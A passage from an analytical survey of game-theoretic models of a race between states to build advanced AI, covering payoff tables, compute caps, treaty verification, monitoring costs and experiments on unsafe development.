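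Suppose two teams have an enmity (e) of 1, µ is 1.5, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety (s) by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the gain is 0.0067s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the added 0.01 risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss until s falls to 0.75, so both teams stop there and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. With n teams, the same steps give s = µ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1.

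The table applies the model's formulas to other cases with µ = 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, enmity, extra teams and knowledge of the teams' capabilities all increase the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety until the rival would gain nothing by undercutting it. Inspections of one another's restraint could therefore make a race more dangerous if the restraint later failed. A larger µ reduces the danger, because skill then matters more than risk-taking. When skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can help, since the winner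 is likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble.

In the model, every team has to race and one of them always builds the AI, so it can be used to study how dangerous a race becomes, but not whether rivals could avoid one.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) object in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that race models mostly assume the winner takes everything. Several developers might prosper side by side, as the makers of open and proprietary models do now. They also note that many of the worst risks may fall first on a system's own developers and users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidental harm from their own arsenals. Restraint depends less on trust when more of the harm falls on whoever crosses the threshold.

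The payoffs also determine whether a rule that forces everyone to hold back helps. In the prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both cross, the rule leaves each player 1 point better off. If only those who cross lose 2 points, nobody would cross anyway, so the rule changes nothing. If crossing proved so safe and useful that each player got 4 points when both crossed, the rule would leave each player 1 point worse off.

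### Whether rivals only need to trust each other

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what advocates of a race assume. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about survival. If so, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous even for the likely winner:

- Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
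- An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. The lead would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, which is also when control is hardest.
- Even a superintelligence under control would give a few people enough power to overturn a democracy.

One paper concludes that states face a *trust dilemma*, also called an assurance game. In its illustration, each side receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and its rival receives 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back yields 10p and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), so it should hold back if p is at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Monitoring could therefore be far from perfect and still give states enough confidence to hold back.

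Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so building is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent confident that China would too. The examples differ because mutual restraint has a large value of its own in the first, while in the second only the chance of the worst outcome matters. Knowing that the race is a trust dilemma is therefore not enough to tell how much trust it requires.

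An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects any reliance on trust. It treats the race as strictly winner-takes-all and losing sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction. A government with those preferences would race despite the shared danger, so restraint would require, in the essay's words, "a fundamental restructuring of the game itself".

### How much the winner would gain

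Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much there is to gain from winning the race. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. First they lower the payoff when both sides race, because haste leaves less time for safety research, legislation and diplomacy. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone, because being first may not bring dominance. They caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

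| Payoff to a state | Advocates' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their main doubt about the prize is that a small lead may be worth little. An AI 30 steps ahead of today's might defeat one 15 steps ahead, but perhaps not one 29 steps ahead. Large leads may also be hard to keep. Followers can copy a leader's methods, train on its models' answers or steal the models outright. AI companies generally rate 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the best-resourced states. A rival falling behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

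A self-reinforcing burst of AI research might still open a large gap between rivals quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a burst would make loss of control more likely, and that a state which has lost control of its AI does not dominate anyone. This weakens the case for racing, but it would not persuade a government confident that its own engineers can keep control.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar dispute about nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. Even a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

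Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from their last column that racing is no longer a dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, since racing still never does worse than holding back and does better whenever the rival races. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint yields 3p and racing yields 2p + 1, which is larger unless p is exactly 1. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint therefore does better by racing. Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium here, but it is not evolutionarily stable, because racing does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races.

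Restraint becomes robust if the payoff to a lone racer falls below 3. At 2, for example, a state should hold back if it is at least 50 per cent confident that its rival will. The rest of the paper gives reasons for using a lower figure. Human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, and rivals could threaten to sabotage anyone who raced. The argument for restraint therefore depends more on these dangers than on doubts about the prize. Those doubts alone only reduce the lone racer's payoff to what a state gets when nobody races.

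Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also stress that a state's own conduct affects p. A government that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary. In 2025 they saw no real race to superhuman AI, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

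### A model in which the stakes decide the game

These papers choose their payoffs for illustration. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead derive the payoffs from four quantities. Their group includes Aguirre and Dung, who both oppose a race. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose once whether to race or to pause, and the result depends on:

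- Δ, the leader's lead in capability, which is 0 if the two are level.
- W, the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C, the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. It falls on both states and can exceed 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

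In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes its AI completely safe, while a state that races gains speed worth 0.15 units of capability but accepts a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

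P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

If only one races, its extra speed is added to its side of the comparison. A state's expected payoff is then

P(it wins) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(it loses) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

Two evenly matched states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time. If the rival pauses, pausing too yields 0.5. When C is 1, racing yields 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so the state races. When C is 2, racing yields 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.30), or 0.45, so the state pauses. The table extends the calculation and adds how confident each state would need to be in its rival's restraint.

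| Cost of lost control, C | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Equilibria | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.28 | Both race | Cannot be enough |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.45 | −0.06 / 0.13 | Both pause, or both race | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 / 0.20 | −0.31 / −0.18 | Both pause, or both race | 31% |
| 10 | 0.50 / −0.53 | −1.04 / −1.08 | Both pause | None |

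The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the next two are assurance games. In the last row, restraint is a dominant strategy. The exact boundaries come from setting the payoffs for pausing and racing equal. If q is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, pausing is its best reply to a pause when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q/0.15 − 1,

and its best reply to a race when

C ≥ 0.85W(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q/0.15 − 1.

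For the evenly matched states, these boundaries are at 1.59 and 8.86.

A clear lead creates a fourth possibility. With Δ at 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. Both race if C is below 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values only the leader pauses. At C = 2, for instance, the leader would rather accept a lower chance of winning than add to the danger, while the follower can raise its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. The leader's restraint still cuts the chance of losing control from 15 per cent to about 6, but the leader would have to tolerate a rival that exploited its caution.

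With that lead, a lack of trust never prevents a pause. When C is above 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is to pause too. Evenly matched states can pause at a lower C, but only if each believes the other will too.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower boundary for evenly matched states drops from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers it to 0.76, since extra speed is worth less when luck decides more of the outcome. A state that put the risk of racing at 5 per cent, and gained correspondingly less speed from it, would pause only if C were at least 2.93. Governments that agree about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how likely the catastrophe is.

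### Pausing on the way to superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, and when both states pause, one of them still wins. The model's best outcome is that somebody builds superintelligence safely. The model also includes no penalty for delay, although a country might lose years of medical or economic benefits by waiting.

With small changes, the model can describe states staying below a threshold. In this version, a state that holds back can never win, a lone racer always wins, and each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5. With W = 1, evenly matched states and a rival that holds back, racing yields 0.85 − 0.15C, so holding back is the best reply if C is at least 2.33. If the rival races, holding back yields −0.15C and racing yields 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is then better by 0.425 however bad a catastrophe would be, because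 the danger is 15 per cent whether one state races or both do.

Pausing can be a dominant strategy in the original model only because a careful state may still finish first and so prevent a careless rival from causing a disaster. States that intended never to build a superintelligence would lose that benefit, so they would have to rely on each other's restraint however large C became. With C at 4, each would need to be 63 per cent confident that the other would hold back, compared with 31 per cent in the original model.

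Roussel and colleagues also expect that if states could choose repeatedly, pausing would stay rational only until further safety work brought smaller gains than getting ahead of the rival. Their model has a single round, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, successful safety research would eventually end the pause. Supporters of a pause may want that outcome, but it means the pause would not be a lasting limit.

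### When states care mainly about relative power

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* reaches the opposite result with a much simpler model of rival economies. A state's security is

U = m − ψm′,

where m is the capability of its own AI, m′ is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. Making AI safer slows the growth of its capability. Each state therefore cuts safety to the lowest workable level, whatever its rival does.

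Suppose that racing raises a state's capability from 1 to 2. Racing then adds 1 point to the state's score whatever its rival does, so it is a dominant strategy. The size of ψ affects only whether the states end up better or worse off when both race than when neither does. With ψ at 1.5, each scores −0.5 if neither races and −1 if both do, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With ψ at 0.5, each scores 0.5 if neither races and 1 if both do. By this measure the race benefits both states, and it is harmful only because of dangers that the formula omits.

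If racing by either state also lowered each state's payoff by more than 1 point, the game would become an assurance game. The paper leaves this loss out of the formula on the grounds that states fear defeat by a rival now, whereas misaligned AI is a later danger. Its prediction therefore matches that of Roussel and colleagues when C is close to zero. The two models make different assumptions about what governments take into account, and game theory cannot show which is correct.

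*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national power, likewise suggests that arms races might follow if governments focus on their rivals' relative strength in AI. Some American leaders do focus on this. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

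Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments are giving more weight to loss of control. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration in 2023 that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and several then set up safety institutes. These steps show that officials know of the danger, but not that any government thinks it outweighs the prize, and signing a declaration is much easier than giving up a lead. Roussel and colleagues also find that room for a moratorium currently appears limited. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a newsletter post about the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven calls it "a separate question" whether the conditions for one already exist.

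Governments might also ignore superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Dismissing it would lower their estimates of both the danger and the prize. Governments might not race towards superintelligence on purpose, but they would have little reason to stop companies from building it for profit.

### When the game continues

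Even states that care only about relative power might hold back if a breach now would worsen their later relations. In the repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma, states can sustain restraint by each threatening to cross in every later round if the other breaches once, provided that later rounds matter enough. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. It combines the chance that there will be another round with how much the government cares about that round.

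The necessary weight is the one-off gain from crossing alone, divided by the difference between a lone crosser's payoff and the payoff when both cross:

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

The first set of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* also gives one half. The second set gives one third, because mutual racing is worse there and so is a stronger threat. A government that looks only to the next election may not reach either figure. Roussel and colleagues cite the four-year American presidential cycle as a reason short-term decisions may go against a country's long-term interest.

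The calculation assumes that the injured state can retaliate. Suppose instead that a lone crosser has a probability d of gaining a permanent and decisive advantage. It then receives 4 in every later round, because its rival can no longer respond. With probability 1 − d the rival catches up and both receive 2 from then on. Restraint now requires

δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − d)).

If d is one quarter, the necessary weight rises from one half to two thirds. If d is above one half, the necessary weight exceeds 1, so no amount of concern for the future can sustain restraint.

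The doubts about a decisive advantage matter most here. Theft, imitation and sabotage make it more likely that a rival can catch up, so they lower d and keep the threat of retaliation credible. Weak security at AI companies might therefore help states keep holding back, though it would also make dangerous models easier for others to steal. Retaliation also depends on noticing a breach in time, which a secret project could prevent.

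### Limits below superintelligence

A limit on autonomy could apply to systems much weaker than superintelligence. Aguirre's threshold covers general agents that match human experts across a broad range of tasks, and such agents might cause fraud, accidents or unemployment without threatening every country's survival. The conclusions of Katzke and Futerman and of Roussel and colleagues apply to such a limit only if crossing it brings a comparable shared danger, for instance because it leads quickly to superintelligence.

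The prize is different too. Katzke and Futerman think that countries would benefit from AI below superintelligence mainly by spreading it through their economies, and that rivals could keep up as they do so. They also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. If the benefits are mainly economic, a country would cross the threshold to get them whether or not it feared its rivals. Sytsma's simulations suggest that the gain in growth could be large. None of the race models includes an economic gain that every country can have at once. If that gain were large enough, both countries would be better off crossing, and there would be no dilemma for an agreement to solve.

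If states still gain more when all hold back than when all cross the threshold, repeated play supports a low threshold better than fear of catastrophe does. A country that allowed autonomous agents a year early would gain some income and perhaps some military strength, but its rivals could follow and the game would continue. Retaliation would therefore enforce a lasting limit more easily if the limit applied well before any system could give one side a decisive victory.

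## Agreements to hold a limit: verification, enforcement and time

Retaliation can keep rivals below a limit only if they detect a breach in time to respond. An agreement therefore needs *verification*, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Inspectors would have to check that a country uses its declared data centres only as it says it does, and that it has no hidden ones.

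These agreements also need a measurable quantity to limit. Autonomy is a poor choice because a developer can change it by altering the software around a model. Most proposals limit computing power instead, since large collections of AI chips are expensive and hard to hide.

### Where four proposals draw the line

Aguirre wants different rules for superintelligence and for the general agents at his autonomy threshold. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes to block superintelligence with hard caps on computation, measured in *FLOP* (arithmetic operations). The total computation used to produce any model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote in 2025. No system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

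Chip makers could help enforce these caps. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the circuit patterns on AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Each chip could hold a secret key for signing messages, and could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. An inspector could also check roughly where a chip was. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the inspector.

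Aguirre concedes that such caps would probably not prevent dangerous general agents unless the caps were quite low. To control those agents, he relies on liability at first and on licensing later. Anyone who built or ran a highly autonomous, general and capable system would have to pay for the harm it did, even without proof of fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. The rules in the essay's appendix would apply ordinary liability to weak systems and to models that used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Liability makes building a capable, autonomous general agent expensive but does not forbid it, so a company convinced that its agent was safe might still go ahead. Aguirre does not want a permanent ban either, and would let people decide later whether to build AGI if they learned how to control it.

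*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised. It would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run at full speed for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

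The MIRI agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". But people could keep using existing models, some of which already work as agents, so the agreement would limit AI capability without necessarily keeping a civilisation below a low autonomy threshold.

In *AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommend that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course they call Plan A. In their scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two countries would jointly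 control the supply of new chips. They would also find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect.

Plan A is a supervised route to full autonomy that includes a long pause, which comes well after the autonomy threshold. During the pause, up to billions of AI experts capable of most white-collar jobs would work inside secured data centres. Once people were confident that these systems shared their aims, they would give the systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons.

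Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. These rules would limit the speed of progress but would not set a level at which it must stop.

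### How long a country has to answer a breach

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long a pause could last between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's methods. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap.

If the leader stops, the follower gains less from diffusion as it draws closer, and has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. With a constant research speed, it catches up after

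T = ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion at first contributes four times as much as research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about 12 months.

If both countries pause and the follower later restarts in secret, the capability gap will be the same as when the pause began, but both countries will have kept installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it waited a year, and 5.74 months if it waited two.

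If the leader can restart at once, this catch-up time is also its *response window*, the time it has to respond to a secret breach before the breach becomes decisive. A delay in restarting shortens the window by the same amount.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

In Gan's main example, each country receives 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it receives 3.2 and the other receives 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs combine assumed values for survival and strategic control with assumed risks of catastrophe: 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race.

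The countries can agree to pay for monitoring of intensity m, which costs each of them 27m and would detect a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of detecting a breach within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that detects a breach will restart its own programme, because racing yields 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The country that cheated then also gets 1.0.

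A country complies if the certain 2.5 is at least as good as the gamble of cheating:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw), which means mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

It agrees to pay for the monitoring only if a monitored pause is at least as good as a race:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, which means m ≤ 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. In general, if C is the payoff when both pause, B the payoff from an unanswered breakout, R the payoff from a race and c the cost of each unit of monitoring, cooperation is possible when

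ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w ≤ (C − R)/c.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters a breach, and the right side is the most a country will pay for. If the countries' payoffs or windows differ, the agreement must satisfy the stricter limit on each side. The table shows how the example changes during the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed, m | Payoff from a monitored pause | Payoff from a race |
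|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breach, but it would cost the countries more than they gain from the pause.

In this model, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating gives inspectors only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breach in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government might want to be fairly sure of catching a cheat. In the example, neither country would pay for that much monitoring. Even at the start, the most that either would pay for gives a 49 per cent chance of discovery in time.

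### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

The end date depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
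| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which raises the value of complying and leaves more to spend on monitoring. At half the cost of monitoring, the planned 36-month length of the pause sets the limit at month 31.8, because by then a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

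A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so no agreement can start at the original cost of monitoring, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement between them is possible only if a cheating country would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to do decisive harm.

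Gan describes the payoffs and costs as illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real treaty. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every date, even with affordable monitoring.

How far the result applies also depends on the model's assumption that being overtaken is decisive. In the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to surpass human experts in every field. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

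The threat to restart can also fail because the fear of catastrophe that gives rival states a reason to pause can make them unwilling to punish a breach by racing. In Gan's scenario for the technical side of the model, racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 36-month joint pause carries 2.3 per cent. Given those risks, a leader that discovered a breach early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

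Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any of these periods, but it would also restrict cheats far more tightly. Gan's follower secretly uses a whole country's computing power. If auditors controlled 98.5 per cent of the chips, a secret programme would have only the rest. By Gan's equation for research progress, a programme that starts level with its rival but has 1.5 per cent of the rival's computing power, and cannot add more, would need between 8 and 12 years to achieve what an open programme could in its first 12 months, depending on whether it devotes all or half of its chips to research. The AI Futures Project itself estimates, according to Alexander, that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. How long the agreement lasts therefore depends on whether inspectors can stop a country from secretly misusing the chips they know about.

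### How cheaper chips and better algorithms erode a limit

Even with perfect compliance, a fixed limit on computation allows more capable AI every year. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the price of computing power fell by about 30 per cent. If both trends applied to general AI, they would undermine the MIRI agreement within a decade. The table shows the example of a model that initially takes 10^24 FLOP to train.

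| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time needed on 16 H100s | Price of equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | $500,000 |
| 5 | 10^22 | 1 week | $84,000 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 2 hours | $14,000 |

After ten years, anyone with $14,000 could train such a model in an afternoon on chips the agreement allowed them to keep at home. By then, a run just below the ban would be equivalent to about 10^28 FLOP at the original efficiency, ten times Aguirre's cap.

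Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improve, and the proposals by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues both have adjustable thresholds. To keep capability constant at these rates, governments would have to cut the MIRI threshold from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP in ten years. But inspectors would then have to monitor machines that thousands of small firms and universities could afford.

Each new cut also requires agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how the two countries would watch and threaten each other, but hardly explains how they would make decisions. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that initially contains only the United States and China, because a small body can change the rules quickly. The council could still deadlock if one member gained more than the other from a lower cap.

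Limiting hardware growth would solve part of the problem, because in Gan's model the time a cheat needs to catch up would stop shrinking during the pause if computing power stopped growing. Plan A instead lets computing power grow enormously, with AI companies using it under supervision. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the accumulated computing power would make AI progress much faster if the deal collapsed. Someone already almost certain that AI will cause extinction loses little by accepting that danger. But the extra computing power could greatly increase the risk if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented a runaway burst of AI research.

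Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. In Forethought's example, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and the chips in them stop working unless China keeps sending coded permission to continue. China could halt American AI development as soon as it detected a breach. If both countries were under such an arrangement, neither would need long to respond to a breach, but each would have to accept that its rival could switch off much of its economy.

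Limiting hardware could also make a secret stock of chips more dangerous. A stock of 100,000 would matter little in a world with vast supervised data centres, but could be decisive if other countries had dismantled their chip industries. Ordinary devices might eventually need limits as well. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret today. If production were heading for twice its current level, the options under Plan A would be tradable production quotas or consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI.

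Hardware limits don't stop algorithms from improving. A research ban would probably slow that improvement, since past rates come from years of open competition, but ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their research. This prevents any country from gaining a secret lead in methods, but it also lets hidden projects use each improvement.

Alexander concludes that the deal has to achieve its purpose within a few decades. He expects political tensions to break it eventually, hidden chips to become dangerous after a decade or more, and better technology to let small groups train dangerous systems. The MIRI agreement could last longer if its research restrictions worked, but no country has tried to restrict algorithms for that long while still using the systems built with them.

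### When inspection itself threatens security

Governments may refuse inspections even if they are willing to comply with the limit. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whose work Gan summarises, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who could tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model might also learn its trade secrets, what military work it does or how to sabotage it.

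Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but the example can also include such a threat. Suppose admitting inspectors causes each country a security loss of 0.3, whether or not anyone cheats. Each country will then spend at most 1.2 on monitoring, down from 1.5. The critical window rises from 6.89 to about 8.6 months, and cooperation ends around month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the security loss reached 1.5, the countries would never agree, however few resources monitoring used.

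Better technology could let inspectors check compliance while seeing less sensitive information. Aguirre thinks regulators could rely on readings from the chips, without seeing any data or models. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposed agreement. Alexander estimates that suitable monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to test such methods. Until someone builds one, nobody can know whether inspectors could detect a breach without learning things that would threaten the country they inspect.

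### Whether a lasting limit needs oppressive enforcement

Some critics of these proposals fear that enforcement would do more harm than the AI it prevented. They object to the comparison between AI chips and uranium. A government can control uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates, but AI chips have many legitimate uses, so a regulator would have to know what people were computing to find the few forbidden ones. Whoever ran that system would control a resource the whole economy needed, and might use that control to stay in power permanently. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

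Alexander replies that Plan A's rules resemble the American rules for addictive medicines. Factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections, while people with ordinary laptops would notice no change. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary users are unlikely to own one. He estimates that the rules would make the AI chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of industries, but would raise prices by only a few per cent. He also accepts a real loss of freedom, because after 2030 companies could no longer train new models for anyone to download and modify.

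Alexander's comparison is convincing while dangerous AI needs thousands of specialised chips. It weakens as the necessary hardware gets cheaper, and he writes that stopping this trend entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic progress. He avoids the problem by wanting the deal to end within a few decades, but a civilisation that meant to stay below full autonomy permanently could not do the same.

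A civilisation could try to stop progress in chips and algorithms early, while only a few factories and laboratories would have to comply. That would give up some economic growth but spare most people any surveillance. If it waited until an ordinary computer could train a dangerous system, it would have to watch everyone who owned a computer.

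## Experiments with people and language models in race and threshold games

The models of races and treaties make assumptions about how decision-makers weigh danger against advantage. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by paying people to play similar games, or by giving the games to language models. The games test whether players hold back when going further is tempting, and what makes them stop holding back. They do not measure the automation share or the autonomy of any system.

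### A race between pairs of players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online as rival companies developing a technology. They adapted the game from an earlier theoretical model by Han and other colleagues. In each round, both players choose between safe development, which moves them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. Each earns 1 point if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

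Players who choose unsafe development risk a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race, but only if they win or tie. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player chose unsafe development. If the maximum is 60 per cent, a winner who played unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The table shows the expected points for players who never change their choice, and how often people played unsafe from the second round on.

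| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One always unsafe, one always safe | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 | 56% |

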